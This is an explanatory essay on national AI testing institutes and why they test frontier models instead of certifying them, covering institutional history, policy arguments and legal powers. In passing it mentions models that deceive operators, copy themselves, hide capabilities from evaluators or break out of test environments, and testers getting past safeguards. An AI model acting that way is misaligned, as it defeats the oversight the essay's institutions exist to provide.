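# Government testing of AI models: why national institutes test rather than certify

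## What government AI testing institutes are, and how testing differs from certification

A government AI testing institute is a public body that examines AI models and reports on them, mostly to officials and the companies that built them. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Staff test whether a model could help somebody break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and whether it might escape the control of the people running it. They also try to bypass its safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

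Most of these bodies have no power to stop a release. Governments issue certificates or permits for new medicines and aircraft, but their tests of AI models usually end in a report, and the developer decides what to do about it. This raises the questions of why governments chose to test these models rather than certify them, and who, if anyone, can force a developer to act on a bad result. It also matters a great deal whether state testers keep up with the industry, because officials may learn little about this autumn's model from a test of last spring's.

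### One imaginary model and the ways to check it

Testing, auditing and certifying differ greatly in who is responsible for what, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose a company has just trained a model, Osprey, that has one serious fault. It refuses a direct request for help with a chemical weapon, but a patient user can persuade it to help.

The company might first let a government institute run an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do despite its safeguards. If this happens before the company releases Osprey, it counts as pre-deployment testing. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and extra training. A tester who gives up after one refusal could wrongly report that Osprey is harmless.

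At the end, the institute's staff write a report of their measurements, such as how many chemistry problems Osprey solved and how many hours they needed to get past the safeguards. The institute vouches for those measurements, but nobody certifies that Osprey is fit for release, and no score makes release illegal. The institute reports any problems to the company and to its own government, and the company may then repair the safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. A poor result could still lose the company business. According to NIST, the US national standards agency, its AI testing center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

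Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets a published standard. It cannot begin until someone has agreed on and written down what counts as good enough, whereas an evaluation can be useful without a pass mark. The standard might require, for instance, that a skilled attacker with forty hours gets no usable weapons instructions out of the model. The certifying body checks Osprey against the standard, and if the model passes, an officer signs a certificate that names the version and the standard. Because of its fault, Osprey gets no certificate. If the standard is voluntary, the company loses a selling point, but if a law requires proof before sale, the company cannot sell Osprey there. Lawyers in the EU and elsewhere use the term "conformity assessment" for the steps by which a maker shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it.

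Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent. An accrediting authority examines a laboratory's staff, methods and independence before accrediting it, but does not assess Osprey itself. If the laboratory later passes Osprey after careless testing, the authority can withdraw its recognition.

An audit is an outside check of whether a developer follows stated rules or its own commitments. The auditor doesn't have to run the model. If the company has promised to test every model for chemical weapons knowledge before launch, the auditor asks for the test records and the name of whoever approved the release, and signs an opinion. A bad opinion may embarrass the company, or put it in breach of a law that requires compliance. But a company that promised very little and kept those promises could pass its audit without fixing Osprey's fault.

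In practice, legislators mix these tools. In July 2026, six members of the US House of Representatives proposed a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to independent security audits, and the Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Part of what the bill calls an audit looks more like an evaluation, because developers would hand over the models themselves.

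Under licensing, the company may not release Osprey without a government's permission. The government can withhold permission because it isn't convinced that Osprey is safe, without having to prove that it is dangerous. American officials also speak of "pre-clearance", which the Trump administration was reportedly considering for new models in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the president's Executive Order 14409, issued that June, provides for a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models. The order uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

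Enforcement is the legal power to demand information, order changes, block a product or fine its maker. It results in an order or a penalty notice, and the official who signs it needs authority under a statute. An enforcement agency could act against Osprey on the strength of an institute's evaluation, an auditor's opinion or a newspaper story. Reuters reported that another American proposal of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal authorities the power to halt AI models. The power to test a model is separate from the power to stop it, and different agencies often hold the two powers, where they exist at all.

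If the company publishes Osprey's parameters, Osprey becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can run or alter. The government can still fine the company, but it can't recall the copies. Testing becomes easier because the institute no longer needs the developer's cooperation to obtain the model. The US center has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

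### The British institute and its founding paper

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in early November 2023 at the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government described it as the first body of its kind in the world. The institute made Britain's existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. The United States, Singapore and the developer Google DeepMind agreed to be partners.

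The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper for Parliament, set out the institute's role. It argued for a state tester because most evaluation of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. It also said that some tests required secret knowledge about weapons or national security that only governments could provide. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

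The paper listed four areas for early evaluations:

- capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses, such as biology, chemistry and hacking
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and harm to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- loss of control, for example a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

The paper said that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." Its evaluations would not aim to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and it would not be responsible for release decisions. The ministers' technical reason was that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a system can do, and might not be able to assure anyone that its safeguards work. An institute with these doubts about its own tests has good reason not to issue certificates. The paper called a better understanding of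 capabilities and risks the first step, which would then inform Britain's regulation of AI rather than permanently replace it.

The institute kept to this position when it began work. The trade association techUK (2024) described the institute's tests as early warnings of potential harm and a "supplementary layer of oversight", with developers still deciding whether to release their models. The institute planned to publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. This confidentiality is sensible for testing, and it is another difference from certification, where a company must be able to read the standard it has to meet.

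### The American institute and the changes of name

The US Department of Commerce created its own AI Safety Institute in the same month, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute was part of NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. President Trump rescinded that order after returning to office in January 2025 but did not abolish the institute.

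For some weeks the US institute's future looked doubtful. At the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The institute's staff were not invited. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), published on 20 February, also reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissals of recently hired federal employees.

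In February 2025, after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. (The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) gives the date as January, but the order of events in the Axios report shows it was February.) The initials stayed the same, and people in the field usually write "UK AISI" under either name. The OECD entry attributes the new name to a broader mandate, covering security as well as safety. But the founding paper had already put both in scope in 2023, so the change looks at least partly like one of emphasis. The institute started out under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government's website now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

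In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the American institute a new purpose and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, although no company had been obliged to follow the institute's guidelines. The center stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025) and became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems.

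The center also continued testing models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and a spokesperson confirmed that its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms. Axios saw this as a sharp turn away from the administration's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails.

The center's third name comes from an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for artificial intelligence (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October, news agencies were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In the center's documents, "SI" means what "AI" meant before, and the new name doesn't indicate how intelligent the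 models are.

NIST's current page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the duties of a tester and adviser. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour. But it must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An institute can do this and still measure honestly, though a foreign regulator might reasonably want to know which of these tasks a report was written for.

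Who directs the center has become less clear since the renaming. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials into its own offices. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press account that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Britain's founding paper had stressed independence from commercial pressure, but a testing body inside a ministry is also less independent from the government of the day.

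### The international network and the countries with institutes

Companies release the same model in many countries at once, so governments could easily end up running incompatible tests. In its review of its first year, UK AISI argued that governments should agree in advance which harms concern them and which methods of detecting those harms are valid. In November 2024, the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network was later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name is arguably more accurate, because members compare methods and publish advice on how to measure AI systems but do not issue joint verdicts on whether a model may go on sale.

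The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* noted that by May 2024 Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had testing institutes, and that the EU AI Office was being set up with a mandate to evaluate frontier models. Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia have since opened or announced their own. Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office has enforcement powers as well as a mandate to test. It is the unit of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

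## The arguments for measuring before certifying, and the arguments against

On its first anniversary, Britain's AI Security Institute explained why it exists. If people worry that AI models could help with cyberattacks or resist human control, it said, "then let's measure that risk". Hardly anybody objects to measuring, but people disagree about whether a government should stop there. Those who think it should give six main reasons. Some would justify only delaying certification until the tests improve, while others, if correct, would rule out state certification altogether.

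### The missing pass mark

To certify Osprey, the imaginary model that a patient user can talk into helping with a chemical weapon, an official needs a threshold that separates acceptable test results from unacceptable ones. The threshold is useful only if there is evidence that models that fail it are more dangerous than models that pass. Nobody has validated such a threshold for the gravest risks from frontier models, so an official who signed a certificate now would be claiming more than they could know.

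Staff at the UK AI Security Institute made this argument in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written late in the institute's first year. They judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, takes a similar view. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature".

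The British staff also described what setting a proper threshold would take. Testers would first map a path to harm, such as the steps by which a novice might use a model to attack critical infrastructure. They would then identify the capability that would remove an obstacle on that path, build tests for it, and decide in advance which scores cross the threshold. Each stage is hard. Testers can't safely measure whether a model helps somebody cause mass casualties, so they use harmless substitute tasks and have to show that results on these predict how much the model would help with the dangerous ones. The institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of a low score in another.

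But a certifier doesn't always need a numerical pass mark. In some industries the company writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that its product is acceptably safe in a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, cites Britain's Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, which require energy companies to produce them. A law could ask the same of Osprey's maker without first settling how many hours of attack the safeguards must survive. That would make the missing pass mark less of an obstacle, but an official would still have to judge whether the argument was good enough. The paper acknowledges that frontier AI lacks the standards that support safety cases elsewhere, and expresses hope that developers' voluntary commitments will help fill the gap.

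A deeper problem with the argument is that experiments alone cannot set a pass mark. Suppose testers establish that Osprey raises an amateur's chance of making a nerve agent from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. Whether a country should accept that increase in exchange for the model's benefits is a political question. British MPs took this view in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They put missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's framework, and they wanted government, accountable to Parliament, to make such decisions. If they are right, a government that waits for its testers to discover the pass mark could wait indefinitely, because it has to make part of the decision itself.

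### Slow standards and fast models

Many parties must agree on a formal standard, which can take years, while developers change their models within weeks. The standard may be out of date by the time anyone can certify a model against it, and the certificate may describe a version of it that nobody uses any more. It seems to follow that governments should measure current models first and write standards later.

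There is some evidence for both premises. The international network of institutes, which has ten members, began work in 2024 and did not complete its first best-practice guidance until July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some of the delay may come from a trade-off between speed and inclusiveness. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, summarises a 2024 analysis by Fort, who found that small groups of institutes respond faster and with more expertise, but that more inclusive bodies give standards more legitimacy and breadth. As for the models, the AI Safety Institute (2024) tested models from successive years on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023.

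The usual answer is that a law can set a duty and leave the details to people who can revise them quickly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written after consulting industry, academics and civil society, recommended this for a planned British AI bill. Parliament would require developers to manage risks, and competent authorities would set thresholds, evaluation metrics and the testers' access to models. This would avoid the slowness of legislation, but it wouldn't help if the authorities couldn't keep up either.

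Test reports, like certificates, can go out of date quickly as AI models change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another with altered safety features. An outdated report misleads its readers, while an outdated certificate might continue to give a company the legal right to sell the model. That risk justifies caution, but it seems to me a stronger argument for certificates that expire, or that lapse when the developer changes the model, than for having no certificates.

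### What a state certificate might do to courts, buyers and rivals

If a government certifies an AI model and somebody then uses it to make a weapon, the company will cite the certificate in court, and the victims may seek compensation from the government. A government that wants the developer to remain responsible therefore has a reason not to certify. The UK's AI Safety Institute protected itself early on by giving developers its feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". The Tony Blair Institute likewise wanted the companies that develop or deploy AI systems to remain responsible for the systems' safety.

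Some reformers would shift liability on purpose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write standards and certify developers against them, so that the state itself never vouches for a model. Certified developers would get a "safe harbor", or protection from some legal liability, for as long as they complied. The danger is that private certifiers would compete for developers' business by being lenient. To notice this, the commission would need much of the technical judgement that governments say they lack. The proposal also relies on competition to produce better methods, and on AI to automate some of the testing and monitoring.

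Certification could also favour established companies, because a large developer can spread the cost of paperwork over far more sales than a small one. The Tony Blair Institute proposed exempting developers with few resources at first. That works as long as only rich companies can train dangerous models, but the position paper itself predicted that open release would become more of a problem as training costs fall.

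The worry about false assurance is harder to settle. Buyers might take a certificate for Osprey as a promise about every product built on it, although the Ada Lovelace Institute found that tests of an underlying model reveal very little about the safety of an app that uses it. Yet a test without a certificate can mislead in the same way. Osprey's maker could truthfully announce that a government institute had examined the model before launch, and leave out that the testers got past its safeguards in an afternoon. Most customers would take the announcement as an endorsement. The AI Security Institute lists support for public confidence among the benefits of independent evaluation, and that confidence is what makes such an announcement commercially valuable.

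The institute can point to its disclaimers, but few customers will read them. A certificate at least refers to a published standard that a journalist can look up. A simpler remedy than certification would be to let companies mention a state test only if they also publish what the testers found.

### Access and goodwill

Testing before release depends on companies handing over their models. A company has reason to cooperate if it expects a private list of faults to fix, but reason to stall if it expects a bad result to bring a fine or a ban. On this argument, an institute learns more if it has no power to impose either.

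The Tony Blair Institute compared UK AISI to NIST and Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, both of which are respected for their expertise and do not regulate. It warned that giving AISI regulatory powers would undermine its trusted position and its working relationship with industry.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all agreed to share frontier models with the government institute before deployment. But in May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the early access that the government institute had requested. The government institute had no more power to punish developers then than it has now, so lacking that power isn't enough to secure their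 cooperation.

In a more recent interruption, the White House asked leading developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report recounted in Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Access returned after 17 days. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill also depends on the cooperation of their home government.

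A British law compelling access might not have helped much. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. That would give Britain some leverage over a reluctant company, but much less over one whose own government has told it to wait.

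The Tony Blair Institute would keep UK AISI purely technical and leave punishment to regulators, but it would also have UK AISI share information with those regulators so that they could hold developers to account. A developer who knows that regulators will see the findings has nearly the same reason to withhold information as if the testers could fine it themselves. Separating testing from punishment therefore preserves candour only if the findings stay with the testers, or if a law makes candour less necessary. The candour argument is a decent one for a tester without powers, but it doesn't show that a country should do without a regulator.

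### Secret knowledge and independence

A tester may need knowledge that governments keep secret to judge whether Osprey's advice on nerve agents would work. Private auditors mostly lack that knowledge, and developers profit from a reassuring result. A government has the knowledge and doesn't profit from selling the model, so it should do the testing. The UK government relied on both points when it founded its institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute later added that even mapping the paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors.

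This reasoning supports having the state measure, but it isn't an argument against certifying, since an agency with secret knowledge and no sales to protect would also be well placed to issue certificates.

When testing is secret, outsiders can't check the work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is badly chosen, outsiders lack the access to notice. Other parts of the American system have also become less open. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not make it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The US center has stopped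 publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The extra step would take time, but it would give a second group of experts access to the secret material, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

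A government earns nothing directly from sales of Osprey, but it may still badly want its own country's companies to win, and the informal reporting to the White House that PBS News described could let that wish influence testers.

### The fear of slowing an industry

Ministers hope that AI will make their countries richer. They expect compulsory certification to delay launches and drive investment abroad, and they doubt that rival countries would wait. Testing with voluntary rules looks like a way to learn about the dangers at little economic cost.

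The British MPs cite OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade, equivalent to as much as £38 billion in extra output each year. In the United States, the Trump administration's preference for innovation has supporters outside government. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other governance questions open.

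The MPs use the economic argument in favour of regulation. They say that the gains will come only if people use AI, that people will use it only if they trust it, and that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems have damaged that trust. The Tony Blair Institute also thought that well-designed regulation could speed up adoption by encouraging investment. These are predictions, as is the fear of lost investment. *Signals in the Noise* points out a further weakness in the case for self-regulation: "Voluntary self-governance breaks down under competitive pressure." A company may sincerely promise careful testing and still cut it short when a rival is about to launch.

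It is also unclear how much delay certification would add. The British institute's most thorough tests already take several weeks. If a developer already waits for those results, certification would add little delay beyond the paperwork for a model that passes. It would mainly delay models that fail, and it is meant to stop those.

### Findings without consequences

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the broadest objection, that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute." If testers find that Osprey helps with chemical weapons and the company releases it anyway, the publicly funded testing has not made the public any safer.

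The objection is too strong if taken literally. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before release, according to CEPA. Findings can also matter outside the company. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says officials will use the institute's evidence to inform policy and guide their work with developers.

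However, these consequences depend on the developer's agreement. OpenAI had its own reasons for not wanting to release a model that helps with biological weapons, and repairing a safeguard costs far less than abandoning a launch. The hard case is a developer who disputes the finding, or accepts it and decides that the risk is worth taking. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when government and company assessments differ. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a governance paper, rates UK AISI's accountability as adequate because the institute publishes reports and gives away its testing software, but likewise holds that tools offer "only partial protection" when nobody has the authority to act on what they reveal.

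The same paper warns that legally required evaluation, though necessary, is not enough if a model can hide its capabilities from evaluators. A power to block releases is only as good as the test that triggers it, so people who want such powers need better measurement as much as those who want to wait.

British spending has so far gone mainly to measurement. By the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 count, the government had allocated £400 million to UK AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to start building AI capabilities at existing regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that running an established safety regulator costs more than £100 million a year. A government that intended to act on its testers' findings would have to fund much more than testing.

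### What happened with medicines

The history of American medicines law mostly counts against the argument that measurement has to mature before certification can begin. In 1937 a manufacturer sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died. No law had required such a test. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send officials evidence of safety before selling a new drug and allowed officials to refuse the drug.

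The Act contained no numerical pass mark. It required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", so the standard could develop with the science. Controlled clinical trials became the normal way to test medicines only in the following decades, and Congress did not require companies to prove that a new drug worked until 1962. Regulators already had the power to refuse drugs before these changes, and that power gave companies a strong reason to improve their evidence. Today, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, companies help regulators decide what a trial should measure, but regulators make the final decision on whether a product reaches the market.

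The comparison with drugs has limits. A simple animal test would have exposed the danger of the medicine that poisoned patients in 1937, so lawmakers could demand testing knowing that a crude test already worked. A drug also has a stated dose and use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which favours approval powers for AI, concedes that testers of drugs and engines can be fairly confident about how people will use the product, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to approve. An AI law modelled on the 1938 Act might therefore work best for narrow dangers for which crude tests exist, such as help with biological weapons, and poorly for manipulation or loss of control.

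Congress also acted only after people had died. *Signals in the Noise* argues against copying this pattern, at least for loss of control, because regulators can learn from an accident only if they survive it. The medicines case undermines the claim that governments must perfect their measurements before they take powers, but it is weaker evidence that they would use those powers well on a technology they understand less.

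### How long "too early" can last

Critics suspect that officials could go on saying it is "too early for standards" indefinitely, because AI will always be changing and some tests will always be immature. Britain's legislative history gives some support to this suspicion. In 2024 the government was drafting a bill to make developers' voluntary commitments binding, but in November 2026 MPs were still reporting that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

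The UK's AI Security Institute set out its latest position in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. The institute's staff say that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. They propose to work with developers on the technical practices the institute considers most urgent, to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". They add that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

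This is a change from 2024, when staff of the same institute saw virtually no established standards of best practice and offered only early thoughts on testing. There is now a sequence of trying out practices, agreeing on the best of them, and then writing standards. The staff can also defend the delay by arguing that a standard written in 2024 would probably have concentrated on tests shortly before release and missed the risks that now arise inside the developer's premises. But "could later" gives no date, and a finished standard would still need a body to certify models against it and a law to give the result any force.

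Governments could answer much of the charge of endless delay by saying what they are waiting for. UK AISI named one condition in 2024, when it set out to define in advance which test results would put a model above a danger threshold. Two years later, MPs still listed missing risk thresholds as a gap. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would instead give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, modelled on the categories used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. That is very fast compared with the international network's pace, and the first levels would surely be crude. But officials could revise them as the tests improved, and developers would know in the meantime which safeguards the government expected.

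## Legal texts: who may test, who may compel, who may punish

What governments can do today depends on statutes, executive orders and contracts, which treat five powers separately. A government may be able to ask for a model, demand it, publish what its testers find, stop its release, or fine the company that made it.

An official can ask Osprey's maker for early access without any law, but can demand it only under a statute that obliges the company to hand the model over and sets a consequence for refusing. What testers can publish depends largely on what they promised. If they signed a confidentiality agreement to get Osprey, they can't tell a newspaper how they got past its safeguards. Officials nearly always need explicit legislation to impose a ban or a fine, because both take something from the company.

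The table shows who held these powers in early December 2026. It covers only powers over general-purpose models as such. In all six places, developers must also obey ordinary criminal, consumer and data protection law.

| | Ask for a model | Demand it | Publish findings | Stop a release | Fine the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, through voluntary agreements | No | Yes, within agreed confidentiality terms | No | No |
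| United States (federal) | Yes, through testing agreements and Order 14409 | Not under either | Yes, but the 2024 agreements did not provide for it | Not under Order 14409 | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes (Articles 91 and 92) | Within confidentiality duties (Article 78) | No prior approval, but can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
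| South Korea | Yes | Records and inspections, where officials suspect a breach | Within confidentiality duties | No prior approval, but can order a company to end a breach | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Japan | Yes; companies have a general duty to cooperate | No penalty for refusing | Yes, within agreed terms | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes, through voluntary testing | No | Yes, within agreed terms | No | No |

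### Britain

No Act of Parliament gives UK AISI any powers. The institute is a team inside a government department. Ministers can set up such a team and have it negotiate with companies without new legislation, but they would need legislation to give it the power to enter a company's premises, copy a model or punish a refusal.

The institute therefore works through agreements. The memorandum of understanding that the government signed with OpenAI in July 2025, for example, is not legally binding, so ministers could not sue for breach if OpenAI stopped supplying models. When developers withheld new models for 17 days in September 2026 at the White House's request, there was no remedy under British law.

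Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a government bill would make the companies' testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. The government then repeatedly postponed the bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had already proposed a bill to create an AI authority. It passed the House of Lords in 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. Neither plan has become law.

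In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand information from online services and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act covers services through which people share or search for content, including some chatbots. Parliament passed it in response to illegal and harmful material online and has not extended these powers to the capabilities of frontier models. The Act gives Ofcom no general power, for example, to test whether an unreleased model could help design a nerve agent.

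### The American testing agreements

The US center also depends on agreements. In August 2024, when it still had its first name, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST said at the time that this work built on President Biden's executive order and on voluntary commitments developers had made to his administration. Trump rescinded the order five months later, but the agreements remained in effect.

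The center had renegotiated its earlier agreements by 5 May 2026, when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The changes reflected directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A new administration can thus redirect the testers without asking Congress, provided the companies agree.

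By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Testers from other agencies can take part, and an interagency group of experts, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

NIST adds that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. If Osprey refuses a question about nerve agents, testers can't tell whether it knows the answer, whereas a version without safeguards will answer. They still need the ordinary version to judge how well the safeguards work, since that is the only one the public will get. But a model without safeguards is dangerous and commercially sensitive to lend out, and the agreements' legal status gives the center no power to insist on it. Of everything in the American documents, this practice best supports the argument that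 companies share more with a tester who cannot punish them. The support is limited, because "frequently" doesn't specify which companies do this or for which models.

The agreements are much weaker on publication. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer. NIST says the 2026 agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and keep the government informed. If a company declines to fix a fault, the center can tell other officials, but the announcement describes no further step.

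### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a separate route for testing and put security agencies in charge of it. An executive order instructs officials and cannot by itself oblige a private company to do anything, so a president who wants to compel developers has to use a power that Congress has already granted. In 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report safety tests of their largest models. Trump's order places no such duty on developers.

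In section 1 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump says he refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledges that advanced models raise new national security considerations.

Section 2 concerns defence. Agencies get 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian federal computer systems. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse with industry to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Officials must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government therefore hopes to use the same models that worry it, so it has a reason to want selected users to get them quickly.

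Section 3 sets up the testing and puts three departments in charge of it: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA). NIST, the US center's parent, appears only through its director, who is among the officials the departments must consult. The mention of the director was added late in the drafting, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

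Clause 3(a) requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The clause has no equivalent requirement for biology, chemistry or loss of control. Osprey would not become a covered frontier model by helping with chemical weapons, however much help it gave. The US center's own work extends beyond cyber capabilities.

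The clause leaves the decision to the director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials, but its wording is slightly ambiguous. The departments are to determine the threshold, but the clause then assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read strictly, that might mean only choosing the threshold. But no other clause names anyone to apply the threshold to particular models, so the more natural reading is that the director does both. Mingyan Liu read it this way for the Federation of American Scientists.

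Clause 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" do the following:

- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to such a model, with protection for trade secrets, for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access in order to improve the security of critical infrastructure

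The 30 days come before the company shares the model with selected outsiders, which may be weeks before public release. They are also a maximum, so a company that gave the government access to its model for two days would comply with the clause. The clause does not require the company to change its plans if testers find something alarming.

Clause 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause clearly rejects licensing, but it applies only to that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep whatever powers other statutes give them. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

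Section 4, the only part about punishment, requires the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A developer does not violate it merely by building a model that is good at hacking. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray warns companies that deploy autonomous AI agents to check whether an agent's behaviour could count as unauthorised access.

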